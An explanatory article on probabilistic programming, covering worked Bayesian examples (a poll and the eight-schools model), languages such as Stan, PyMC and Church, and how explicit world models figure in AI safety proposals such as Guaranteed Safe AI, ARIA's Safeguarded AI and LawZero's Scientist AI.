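# Probabilistic programming as a transparent alternative to neural networks

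## What a probabilistic program is

Probabilistic programming means writing statistical models as computer programs. The programmer describes how some data could have come about, including the parts of the process that nobody can observe, and then supplies the data. Software infers the probable values of the unobserved parts. For instance, an epidemiologist might write a program in which an infection spreads at an unknown rate and clinics report an unknown fraction of the cases. Given the reported cases, the software would return a range of plausible rates. The method developed in statistics, but some researchers also want to build AI systems this way. They argue that people could read and dispute such systems more easily than neural networks, and might use them instead for some purposes.

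A probabilistic program looks much like any other program, but it can also draw values at random from a probability distribution and condition on data. Conditioning means weighting the random draws in proportion to how well they fit the data. Almost every programming language can already produce random numbers, so *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) emphasizes conditioning.

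### A poll of 100 voters

In *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Oxford, Staton asks how likely a candidate is to win an election after leading a poll of 100 voters by 51 to 49. The chance of winning is the chance that the candidate's true share of the vote is above one half, which depends on how far a poll of 100 people can be from the true share. Staton hints that the answer is not 51%, which is an estimate of the share itself.

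In readable pseudocode, the model takes four lines:

```
vote_share = sample(uniform(0, 1))
for each answer in the poll:
    observe(coin_flip(vote_share), answer)
return vote_share > 0.5
```

The top line draws the leader's true vote share at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The loop treats each of the 100 answers as a flip of a biased coin that comes up "leader" with probability equal to that share. The last line specifies the quantity of interest, which is whether the leader has a majority.

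A program of this kind is a generative model, which describes how the data could have arisen, including quantities that nobody observed. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable. Here it is the vote share, and the goal is to infer it. The special instruction "sample" introduces an unknown by taking a probability distribution and returning a random value from it. The other special instruction, "observe", takes a distribution and a value from the data, and conditions the program on that value having come from that distribution. The poll program uses "sample" once, for the vote share, and "observe" a hundred times, for the data.

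Bayes' rule, the piece of probability theory that underlies all of this, gives the answer. Write v for the vote share. Then

p(v | poll) = p(poll | v) × p(v) / p(poll)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each of the four terms has a name. The prior, p(v), holds the probabilities of the unknowns before anyone has looked at the data. Here it is flat: p(v) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The likelihood, p(poll | v), is the probability of the data for a given value of the unknowns. If the true share is v, a respondent names the leader with probability v and the rival with probability 1 − v. The model treats the answers as independent, so these probabilities multiply, and 51 answers one way and 49 the other give

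p(poll | v) = v⁵¹ (1 − v)⁴⁹

The marginal likelihood, p(poll), is the average of the likelihood over the prior, in this case the integral of v⁵¹ (1 − v)⁴⁹ from 0 to 1, which works out at 51! × 49! / 101!. It does not depend on v, so within one model it only makes the probabilities add up to one. (It becomes interesting when somebody has two rival models and wants to know which of them made the data more probable.) Dividing by it leaves the posterior, the probabilities of the unknowns once the data are in:

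p(v | poll) = 101! / (51! × 49!) × v⁵¹ (1 − v)⁴⁹

This is a standard bell-like curve, the Beta(52, 50) distribution. The general Beta(a, b) curve is proportional to vᵃ⁻¹ (1 − v)ᵇ⁻¹, so a and b are each one higher than the counts in the poll. The flat prior is Beta(1, 1), and each answer for the leader adds one to the first number, while each answer for the rival adds one to the second. van de Meent and colleagues derive this rule for a single coin flip, where a Beta(α, β) prior and an outcome y (1 for heads, 0 for tails) lead to Beta(α + y, β − y + 1). Applying the rule to each of the hundred answers turns Beta(1, 1) into Beta(52, 50).

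The curve peaks at 0.51 and is wide, with about 95% of its area between 0.41 and 0.61. The chance of winning is the area to the right of 0.5, which can be calculated by hand. If 101 numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the 52nd smallest follows the Beta(52, 50) distribution. It lies above 0.5 when at most 51 of the 101 numbers fall below 0.5, which has the same probability as getting at most 51 heads in 101 tosses of a fair coin. By symmetry, the probability of 50 heads or fewer is 0.5. Exactly 51 heads adds another 0.079, so the leader wins with probability 0.579.

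If a larger poll of 1,000 people splits 510 to 490, the estimated share is still 51%, but the posterior is narrower and the chance of winning rises to about 0.74.

Staton reaches 0.58 without calculus, using a method that also makes the meaning of "observe" concrete. The method runs the model forwards millions of times, each time drawing a vote share, simulating a poll of 100 people and recording who would win. It then discards every run whose simulated poll does not match the real one. The leader wins in about 58% of the remaining runs. The procedure is crude because it keeps only about one run in 101, even if the order of the answers does not matter. Under the flat prior, all 101 possible poll results, from 0 to 100 votes for the leader, are equally likely.

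Anyone who disagrees with the answer can look for the line responsible. The flat prior treats a vote share of 3% as no less likely than one of 50%, which few people who follow two-candidate elections would accept. Replacing it with a Beta(50, 50) prior, which puts about 95% of the probability between 0.4 and 0.6, changes the posterior to Beta(101, 99) and lowers the chance of winning by two percentage points, to about 0.56. Other assumptions are harder to spot. Using coin flips assumes that the pollster reached voters at random, that respondents answered truthfully and that nobody will change their mind before election day. None of these assumptions is written out in the program, so a reader has to know what independent coin flips imply to see them.

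### The model and the algorithm

The four lines contain no instructions for computing 0.58. The hand calculation and the brute-force simulation both solve the same model without changing it. Separating the model from the method of solving it is the central design idea of the field. A probabilistic programming language is a language or library for writing such models, with general inference algorithms that compute or approximate the posterior for whatever model the user has written.

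Without such a language, each model needs its own solver. *Inferring signaling pathways with probabilistic programming*, a paper on chains of chemical signals inside cells, describes the older routine, in which researchers derive the probability function by hand, code it, and then code an algorithm that operates on it. The paper calls this process error-prone. It also discourages revision, because a change to the model can require new mathematics and new code. According to van de Meent and colleagues, most of the effort in a Bayesian analysis traditionally went into redesigning the model, often with a painful new implementation each time.

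The poll is unusual in having an exact solution. For most models, nobody can work out the integral in the marginal likelihood exactly, so the software has to approximate. *Stan* (Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues, 2017), an introduction to the language of that name, tests the software on the same model as the poll, with two successes in ten observations. The exact posterior is Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25. Stan's general-purpose algorithm, which doesn't use that formula, estimated the mean at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.003.

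The separation has limits. Štrumbelj, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues point out in *Past, Present, and Future of Software for Bayesian Inference* that no algorithm works in practice for every model. Users can easily write a model that their software cannot solve, so a person who wants to understand a result needs to know something about the algorithm as well as the program.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It is made up of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and the output a probability for each thing the picture could show. Large networks have many billions of weights.

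A training program sets the network's weights, which usually start out random. It feeds in a batch of examples, compares the network's outputs with the desired answers and computes a score for the error. It then uses calculus to find the gradient, a list of how the error would change if each weight went up slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with the next batch, often millions of times. Training is a search for weights that produce small errors on the examples, whereas a probabilistic program calls for inference, which means working out which values of the unknowns could have led to the data.

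van de Meent and colleagues compare the two approaches on Captchas, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to keep out bots. The neural-network route is to collect a very large number of Captchas, label them by hand and train a network to go from image to text. The other route is to write a program that draws Captchas in the same style, starting from a random string, and then to condition it on the image in question. The result is a posterior over strings. In one of their examples, noise in the image makes it nearly impossible to tell whether the string is "aG8BPY" or "aG8RPY", and the posterior reflects that uncertainty. Captchas suit this treatment, since a computer program drew them in the first place. A program that could draw any ordinary photograph would be far harder to write.

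Suppose somebody trains a network on several thousand past polls and the elections that followed. Given 51 and 49, it outputs 0.61. That could well be a better forecast than 0.58, because the old results carry information about pollsters' habitual errors, which the four-line model leaves out. But a critic who wants to know whether the network treats the respondents as independent cannot read the answer from its weights. No single weight represents independence, or the range of vote shares that seemed plausible beforehand. The way the network handles these matters is the result of many small adjustments during training, and it is spread over many unlabeled weights. The engineers can write down the choices they made, such as which polls to train on, how many layers to use and how to score errors. Those choices constrain the formula that training produces but do not describe it. To find out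 more, a researcher has to experiment on the finished network.

The two kinds of system are less distinct than this comparison suggests. *Probabilistic Models with Deep Neural Networks* lists several newer languages in which a probabilistic program can include neural networks. If a network with a million weights produces the distribution in a program's "observe" line, it is still a probabilistic program, but that line is as hard to read as the network. Van de Meent and colleagues also describe models ranging from engineering simulators in which every intermediate result has a meaning to abstract ones that are much less interpretable by design.

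### From BUGS to the present

The separation of model from solver is older than probabilistic programming languages. In the early 1980s many AI researchers worked on expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement, and they kept the "knowledge base" separate from the "inference engine" that drew conclusions from it. They disagreed about how to handle uncertainty. Lunn, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *The BUGS project*, recall that one prominent statistician dismissed a popular scheme from Stanford as "ad hoc quantitative mumbo-jumbo". BUGS came from a different approach, which applied proper probability theory to a graph of local relationships. Work began in Cambridge in 1989 on a program that could do this for arbitrary models. BUGS stands for Bayesian inference using Gibbs sampling, a method that updates one unknown at a time. Gilks, Thomas and Spiegelhalter (1994),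 in *A language and program for complex Bayesian modelling*, wrote that every application of Gibbs sampling before BUGS had involved one-off code in a language such as C or Fortran. By 2009 the Windows version had over 30,000 registered users, and researchers had applied BUGS to disease mapping, fisheries and archaeology, among other fields.

Church came from AI and cognitive science. A group at MIT introduced it in 2008 and named it after the logician Alonzo Church. Any program in a small general-purpose language could now serve as the model. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2008), in *Church*, give an example in which the user defines how rain and a sprinkler each wet the lawn, states that the grass is wet, and queries whether it rained. Church could also describe situations in which the number of objects is unknown, and users did not have to write special inference code. Languages with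 this freedom are called "universal". Stan was more practical, with a narrower range of models and a faster algorithm for them. Version 1.0.0 came out on 30 August 2012, according to *Stan's 3rd birthday* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

Štrumbelj and colleagues call Stan by far the most popular general-purpose software for Bayesian inference. One of its Python interfaces had about 30 million downloads in 2022, though automated downloads can inflate such counts. Most Stan users never write a Stan program, and instead use packages that offer a simpler way to specify common models and run Stan underneath. The same reviewers consider universal languages still mainly a subject of research. The team behind PyMC (2026), a popular Python library, published version 6.0.2 in May 2026, and Stan reached version 2.40 that September. AI researchers have also regained interest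 in probabilistic programs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that automated researchers should write their hypotheses as probabilistic programs, revise them as code and compare them by marginal likelihood.

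## What is claimed for explicit models, and by whom

People who want to build AI from probabilistic programs usually call them "transparent" or "interpretable". Those words cover several advantages, and a program could have one without the others. The argument splits into four claims:

1. People can read the model's assumptions.
2. People can trace a conclusion to the assumptions and data behind it.
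3. People can change one part of the model without rebuilding the rest.
4. The output includes a measure of how uncertain it is.

Each of them implies a criticism of neural networks.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that an explicit model at least makes those beliefs visible. Without one, the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and in how engineers built the system. Some of the poll program's assumptions are visible only to readers who know some statistics, so a fair test of readability has to involve both the code and the people who need to read the model.

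It is easy to trace a conclusion in the poll program, where anyone can change the prior and see how far the answer moves. Engineers can also record every multiplication behind a neural network's answer, but a person would recognize few of those steps as reasons. The article *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". It also quotes the researcher Bryon Aragam, who thinks designers can build interpretability into even the biggest network from the start.

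Changing the prior takes one edit and leaves the loop unchanged. A network has no single line that sets a prior, so engineers who want it to treat one matter differently usually train it further on new examples, which shifts many weights and can alter unrelated answers. The program takes less work to revise, but its results can still change throughout, because a new prior for one unknown affects the posterior of every other unknown that the data connect to it.

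The contrast is weakest for uncertainty, since neural networks also produce probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues object that many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in new situations. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from a Canadian nonprofit, adds that a language model's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next rather than whether a statement is true. A posterior does give probabilities for the unknown itself, but only on the assumption that the model is correct. The poll program, for example, produces its 0.58 without accounting for respondents who lied. A misspecified model, whose assumptions do not fit the process that produced the data, can be as confidently wrong as any neural network.

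All four claims also depend on variable names, since a reader who sees `vote_share` will assume that the variable represents the share of the vote.

### A rival route to general AI

The most ambitious claim comes from the Probabilistic Computation Project, whose web page is at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The project grew out of work at MIT, where Mansinghka, a co-inventor of Church, was leading a project of nearly the same name by 2015. In a short statement of aims, ProbComp (2026) proposes to scale up probabilistic programs much as others have scaled up neural networks. It calls the plan an "alternative shot-on-goal for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work).

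ProbComp says that its programs differ from neural networks in that they "can report what they know, what they don’t, and why", and that engineers can design, debug and test them in modules. The first half of the quotation is about uncertainty, with a narrow posterior counting as knowing something and a wide one as not knowing it. The "why" is a stronger claim, because a posterior is a set of probabilities with no explanation attached. Somebody still has to work out which assumptions and which data shaped it, and ProbComp does not set out a method for doing that.

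Engineers write some of the code, algorithms learn some from data, and software synthesizes the rest from natural language. Nobody chose the assumptions in the learned code, so a reader who finds a strange line there has no author to ask. The approach also incorporates deep learning, so the contrast with neural networks applies to only part of each system. ProbComp reports large savings in code and electricity, and the savings in code, at least, are relevant to transparency because there is less to read. ProbComp is more cautious about general intelligence, saying only that its results suggest such scaling "may be possible".

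### World models and safety guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues want explicit models for a different purpose, which is to show that powerful AI is safe. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Joshua Tenenbaum, another of Church's inventors. They propose that developers of such AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The guarantee needs three components. A safety specification defines acceptable outcomes mathematically, for example by requiring that a self-driving car's chance of hitting a pedestrian stay below some small number. A world model predicts the effects of the car's actions. A verifier then proves that the car meets the specification, or puts a bound on the probability that it does, assuming the world model is right.

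The AI that drives the car can remain an unreadable neural network under this scheme. Only the world model has to be open to inspection, because the proof is worth no more than the model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. Suppose the verifier has proved a way of acting safe for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The behavior is then safe in reality with probability at least

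(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this comes to only 0.37. Raising it to 0.999 over the same number of steps requires an ε of about one in a million. Someone has to justify that figure, and it is hard to see how they could without examining the model.

The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
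| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | No stated assumptions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which describe what causes what and how likely it is | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated | The whole model, which human experts audit in full |
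| 4 | Models of real phenomena | A formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof alone |

Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs a promising way to write world models, but they don't assign them a fixed level on this scale. They put programs written by a language model at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them, so the same program can move up a level because experts have read it. They put models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions. Epidemiologists, for example, write their simulators by hand without deriving them from physics, and level 3 seems to describe those simulators better.

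The authors concede that a world model will often have to predict human behavior, and they doubt that any model of it could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose listing a set of things a person might do, without giving them probabilities, and requiring a proof that covers every one. This keeps the model readable but makes the proof harder. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a verifier may be able to pass only a very slow car.

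Critics might also say that the world is too complex to model well enough. The paper answers that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI could carry out dangerous, complicated plans only in a predictable world. The second answer shows that accurate models can exist, but it gives no reason to expect a readable one, because the AI's own model might be a neural network that nobody can read.

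Staton takes up the proposal in his slides. He says that the world model should be interpretable and should include physics and psychology, among other things, and he calls probabilistic programming languages "one good candidate". His example is in Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes. In readable pseudocode it runs:

```
threshold = random number between 4 and 7
repeat:
    if the closest pedestrian is nearer than threshold:
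        brake at a random strength around 0.8, throttle off
    otherwise:
        throttle at 0.5, brake off
```

A driving instructor could dispute this rule after a minute's reading. Scenic measures distance in meters, and the driver in the program never reacts to anyone more than 7 meters away, but a car at 50 kilometers per hour needs about 14 meters to brake to a stop. The rule also ignores speed. Less obviously, it assumes that the driver always knows the exact distance to the nearest pedestrian.

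These few lines cover one driver on one stretch of road. Staton asks of a model that would include physics and psychology, "Who writes it?" Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having engineers write the model where the surroundings are well understood, and using machine learning, including language models, where they are not.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple had £59 million to try this out as founding director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded work includes 22 theory projects on languages for world models, specifications and proofs, one of them led by Staton. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper", which would let its output through only with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA set aside £18 million for a single organization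 to develop the machine learning this required.

ARIA never made that award. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

*Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), by the new director, Nora Ammann, sets out the revised plan. The £18 million now goes to tooling, which includes the languages, databases and interfaces that people and AI agents would use to write and verify formal models. Ammann also thinks international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

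The theory projects aim to find a common foundation on which specialists can express and combine their existing modeling languages, including differential equations and probabilistic graphical models. Ammann compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of the database language SQL. The foundation must handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has grounds for choosing any particular probability. An ordinary probabilistic program handles only the Bayesian kind, because it needs a definite prior. In the poll, an analyst who could not choose between the flat prior and Beta(50, 50) might keep both and report that the leader's chance of winning is between 0.56 and 0.58. Reporting a range is more candid about the choice of prior, but the range will be wide whenever the candidate priors lead to very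 different results.

Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the new languages. The plan is to store models and proofs as structured objects, which suit machines better than text files, and to build separate interfaces for human auditors. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions while software checked the proofs. The claim about readability then applies only to those specifications and assumptions, on which everything else depends, and how readable they are depends on the interface as well as the language.

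ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is starting with cybersecurity. Its page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. To prove that a program has no exploitable bugs, researchers need a precise model of a computer, but they can mostly leave out psychology. The programme ends in late 2027, and by then it may have produced little evidence about readable models of messier subjects. Ammann lists epidemiology and climate among later applications, and suggests that the goal there may have to shift from proving models correct to proving them consistent, although a consistent model can still be wrong.

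### How explicit is Scientist AI?

LawZero is also working on guarantees. It is led by Bengio, whom ARIA named scientific director of Safeguarded AI. LawZero's *Research* page describes the predictions of its Scientist AI as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". The main component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For example, it might return 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". LawZero likens the Predictor to a network of theories that a user can query.

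The theory behind the Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) resembles probabilistic programming on a vast scale. It starts from a prior over causal models, treating each model as a computer program and giving shorter programs higher probability. Conditioning on a dataset gives a posterior over all of these programs. The Predictor itself is a neural network, and training pushes its answers toward those the posterior would give, without anyone writing down or listing the programs.

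LawZero wants to introduce explicit hypotheses through the data, by labeling every record as either an established fact or a communication act, meaning that somebody said something. For a communication act, "the author wrote that X" is an observation, and "X is true" is a latent variable whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this as a way to learn from human writing without absorbing the goals and biases in it.

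They come in again through a second learned component, the Explainer, which proposes statements in plain language that bear on a question. Suppose a mathematician asks whether a conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a lemma that would help to prove it. The Predictor might give the lemma a probability of 0.7, and the conjecture 0.95 if the lemma holds and 0.2 if it fails. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The answer is then

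0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725

In practice the system would average over a sample of such statements, and it could show them to the user along with the answer. The mathematician could then object to the lemma, an opportunity most networks don't offer. But the neural network produces the values 0.7, 0.95 and 0.2, and nobody can break them down into further reasons. The Predictor can also skip the Explainer and answer directly.

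Bengio and colleagues argue that a merely plausible explanation would tend to clash with the Predictor's other probabilities, and that training would penalize the clash. They acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs that are never expressed in words. Their safety case depends mainly on a training process that never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, and it doesn't require people to read everything.

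In theory, the design's strongest point is its stated uncertainty. The paper proves that, with enough training, the Predictor will almost never be highly confident where the true posterior is not. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. There are no experiments yet, and the paper gives requirements for labeling the data but no finished algorithm.

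Adam, an older system that studied yeast genes as a robot scientist, held its competing hypotheses in formal logic and revised their probabilities after each experiment, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Because the hypotheses were fully explicit, a biologist could in principle have read through them and removed one. A biologist could also question Scientist AI one statement at a time, but to correct a belief inside the Predictor, LawZero would have to change the data or the prior and retrain the network.

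## Writing the model

To write an explicit model, the author names the unknown quantities, gives each one a prior, specifies how the unknowns produce the data, and marks the observed values. The poll program had a single unknown. A model with ten unknowns better shows what a reader can and cannot learn from the text.

### Eight schools

The usual teaching example is about coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test with scores from 200 to 800. Eight schools ran coaching courses. According to course material from the University of Tartu, each school randomly assigned students to coaching or to a control group, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' mean scores. For schools A to H, the estimated effects were 28, 8, −3, 7, −1, 1, 18 and 12 points. Their standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically is from the true effect by chance, were 15, 10,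 16, 11, 9, 11, 10 and 18.

How much did coaching help at each school? Taking the figures at face value would credit school A with 28 points, although its standard error is more than half of that. Averaging all eight would assume that every course worked equally well. A hierarchical model is a compromise in which each school has its own effect, but the eight effects come from a shared distribution that the model also has to infer. The program below follows the version in Stan's workflow guide:

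```
data {
  vector[8] y;                 // estimated effects
  vector<lower=0>[8] sigma;    // their standard errors
}
parameters {
  real mu;                     // average effect
  real<lower=0> tau;           // spread between schools
  vector[8] theta;             // true effect at each school
}
model {
  mu ~ normal(0, 5);           // prior for the average
  tau ~ cauchy(0, 5);          // prior for the spread
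  theta ~ normal(mu, tau);     // schools share one bell curve
  y ~ normal(theta, sigma);    // estimates vary by chance
}
```

The first two blocks list what the user supplies and what the software must infer. The assumptions are mostly in the last four lines, where the symbol `~` means "is distributed as".

`mu ~ normal(0, 5)` is the prior for the average effect, a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5. It gives about 95% probability to an average between −10 and 10 points, and makes harm as likely as benefit.

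`tau ~ cauchy(0, 5)` is the prior for how much the schools differ. Half of its probability lies below 5 points, but its long tail leaves about a 6% chance that the spread exceeds 50. A Cauchy distribution includes negative values, and `<lower=0>` in an earlier block excludes them, so a reader needs both lines to know what the prior is.

The line `theta ~ normal(mu, tau)` states the hierarchical assumption that all eight true effects come from one bell curve. The modeler therefore claims to know nothing in advance that sets any school apart. A bell curve also makes it very unlikely that one course is far better than the other seven. Anyone who expects such outliers could replace `normal` with `student_t`, a distribution with heavier tails.

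The line `y ~ normal(theta, sigma)` connects the unknowns to the data. It encodes the assumptions that each estimate differs from the true effect by a normally distributed error, that the errors at different schools are independent, and that the standard errors are exactly right.

The poll program used different words for drawing an unknown and for conditioning on data, but Stan uses `~` for both. As Baudart, Burroni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Extending Stan for Deep Probabilistic Programming*, a reader has to look up where the program declares the variable on the left to tell which is meant. The line for `y` is an observation only because `y` appears in the data block.

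### The density of a run

When the model runs forwards, the program picks a value for `mu`, then one for `tau`, then eight for `theta`. The record of these choices is called a trace. In *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024), a trace is a table that matches names to values, and this program's trace has ten entries. Observing a value adds no entry, but rescales the run's weight according to how well the run's choices fit that value.

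The formal meaning of the program is a rule that gives every possible trace a density. (The density of a continuous quantity is the height of its probability curve, which can exceed 1.) The rule multiplies one term for each random choice by one term for each observation:

density(trace) = p(μ) × p(τ) × ∏ p(θⱼ | μ, τ) × ∏ p(yⱼ | θⱼ, σⱼ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply over all eight schools", so the density has ten sampling terms and eight observation terms. Dividing this density by its total over all possible traces, the marginal likelihood, gives the posterior.

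The product also explains how the model pulls the estimates together. Take traces in which μ and τ are both 5, and vary only the true effect at school A. Two of the eighteen terms change. In this table, each is a fraction of the largest value it could have:

| True effect at A | Sampling term | Observation term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 7.3 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 28 | 0.000025 | 1 | 0.000025 |

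An effect of 28 fits the data at school A perfectly, but it lies far out in the tail of the shared curve. The product peaks at 7.3. For any given μ and τ, the peak for school j is at

wⱼ yⱼ + (1 − wⱼ) μ, where wⱼ = τ² / (τ² + σⱼ²)

School A's estimate gets a weight of 25/250, or 0.1, because it is noisy. School E has the smallest standard error and gets 0.24. A larger τ gives every school's own data more weight, and if τ were zero, all eight effects would be equal.

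The modeler doesn't have to choose τ, because the posterior averages over its plausible values. The eight estimates differ by no more than chance errors of this size would produce, which favors small values of τ. Solving the model numerically gives posterior means of about 6, 5, 4, 5, 4, 4, 6 and 5 points, each with a standard deviation of roughly 5. School G's estimate started 10 points below school A's and ends up level with it because it was more precise. Without the hierarchical line, each school would keep its own estimate, as in the separate-effects model in the University of Sydney's course notes.

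That line therefore lowers the estimate for school A from 28 points to 6. A reader can find the assumption in seconds and dispute it, but can only learn how much the estimate depends on it by running the program with and without the assumption.

### Adding an arbitrary score

The product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store, so the software adds their logarithms instead. Stan keeps a running total called `target`, the logarithm of the density, and each `~` line adds a term to it. Stan's manual page *Statements* also describes the instruction `target += ...`, which adds any number the model's author chooses. Other languages call this instruction `score` or `factor`.

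Authors have good reasons to use it. Suppose some schools may never have delivered their coaching, and the author thinks each had an 80% chance of doing so. In a language that allows yes-or-no unknowns, the program can follow the story. In readable pseudocode:

```
for each school j:
    delivered = sample(coin_flip(0.8))
    effect = theta[j] if delivered, otherwise 0
    observe(normal(effect, sigma[j]), y[j])
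```

Stan's parameters have to be continuous, so the author must work out the probability of each estimate under both possibilities and add the logarithm of the weighted average:

```
for (j in 1:8)
  target += log_mix(0.8,
                    normal_lpdf(y[j] | theta[j], sigma[j]),
                    normal_lpdf(y[j] | 0, sigma[j]));
```

The two versions imply the same posterior for the effects. But the second omits the unknown `delivered`, and a reader has to recognize a standard piece of algebra to know that it was there.

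Other uses favor certain values without describing a process that would produce them. For example, Baudart and colleagues quote an official Stan model that lowers the total according to the squared differences between connected points in a network, so neighbors tend to have similar values. Of the 502 official example models in the study, 16.3% add to `target` directly.

Ordinary `~` lines can also mislead, because they are only shorthand for additions to the same total. According to Stan's manual, repeating the line `a ~ normal(0, 1)` adds a new piece of information and narrows the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.71. Similarly, `log(beta) ~ normal(mu, sigma)` gives the logarithm of `beta` a normal distribution only if the modeler adds a correction for the change of scale, called a Jacobian term.

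Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, takes the criticism further. Multiplying the density by any positive number z has the same effect as observing the value 0 from an exponential distribution with rate z, since the density of that distribution at 0 is z. An observation from a suitable normal distribution can have the same effect. Many different accounts of how the data arose can therefore give the same density, and Saad concludes that the program's text alone cannot determine which statistical question it answers. That standard is strict, since anyone who knows the conventions will read the four lines of the eight-schools model in the same way. But a bare score has no conventional reading, and language models trained to write programs can also abuse the freedom to choose any score.

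Some scores do not define a posterior. Saad gives an ordinary-looking two-line example that draws x from a standard normal distribution and then multiplies the density by exp(x²). The multiplier grows faster than the normal density falls, so the total over all traces is infinite, and dividing by it does not give a probability distribution.

Branching programs raise a further problem. Suppose a program flips a fair coin. On heads it observes that a random number between 0 and 1 is exactly 1, and on tails it observes that a second fair coin, coded as 0 or 1, is 1. The standard rule gives heads a weight of ½ × 1 and tails a weight of ½ × ½, so the probability of tails is 1/3. The correct probability is 1, because a continuous random number has no chance of being exactly 1, while the second coin is 1 half the time. The rule goes wrong by comparing a density with a probability. Saad finds the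 same rule behind Stan, PyMC and Gen. The eight-schools program has no branches, so it avoids this error, but a reader who checked a branching program line by line could easily miss it.

### What each kind of language costs the reader

Stan and BUGS are fixed-structure languages in that the list of unknowns is settled before inference starts. In Stan, the list sits in one block. The restrictions that make Stan fast sometimes force authors to replace a natural description with algebra, as with `delivered`. Readers also need to know each language's conventions. In BUGS, the second number in a normal distribution is the precision, or one divided by the variance, so `dnorm(0, 5)` has a standard deviation of about 0.45, not 5.

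Baudart and colleagues proved that any Stan program can be translated into a language based on "sample" and "observe". Their method draws each unknown uniformly from its permitted range and then treats every `~` line as an observation. The result is mathematically correct but odd to read, because it applies "observe" even to quantities that nobody measured.

PyMC and NumPyro are Python libraries, so authors can write models in a language they already use. In PyMC, the core of the eight-schools model is:

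```
mu = pm.Normal("mu", 0, 5)
tau = pm.HalfCauchy("tau", 5)
theta = pm.Normal("theta", mu, tau, shape=8)
pm.Normal("y", theta, sigma, observed=y)
```

This is clearer than Stan in two respects. `HalfCauchy` specifies the whole prior in one place, and `observed=y` marks the data on the line that uses them. But each unknown has two names, one for Python and one in quotation marks for the results table, and nothing ensures that they match. The model also tends to be surrounded by other code. In TensorFlow's tutorial *Eight Schools*, written for another Python library, several plotting commands and an instruction to suppress warnings come before the data. Python libraries also make it easy to put a neural network inside a model.

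Church, WebPPL and Gen allow recursion, which means that a function can call itself, and so the number of unknowns need not be fixed. This function chooses how many distinct types of school there are:

```
function number_of_types():
    if sample(coin_flip(0.5)) is heads: return 1
    otherwise: return 1 + number_of_types()
```

The program returns 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on without limit. Van de Meent and colleagues consider the most important division between languages to be whether they allow only a finite number of random variables or an unbounded number, and they organize their textbook around it. One of their examples is a graphics program that grows a tree by choosing at random where to branch. If a film director requires that the tree not touch a wall, conditioning on that requirement leaves only the trees that meet it. Stan would require listing every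 possible branch in advance, which is infeasible here.

Recursive programs are often short, and their code can follow the real process closely, but they don't give the reader a complete list of the unknowns. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Programming Inference* (2015) notes that both the number and the type of random choices can change from one run to the next, so a reader has to imagine many runs to see what the model covers. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) deals with programs that compute the name of a random choice while they run, so the name can change too, and searching the code for it may find nothing.

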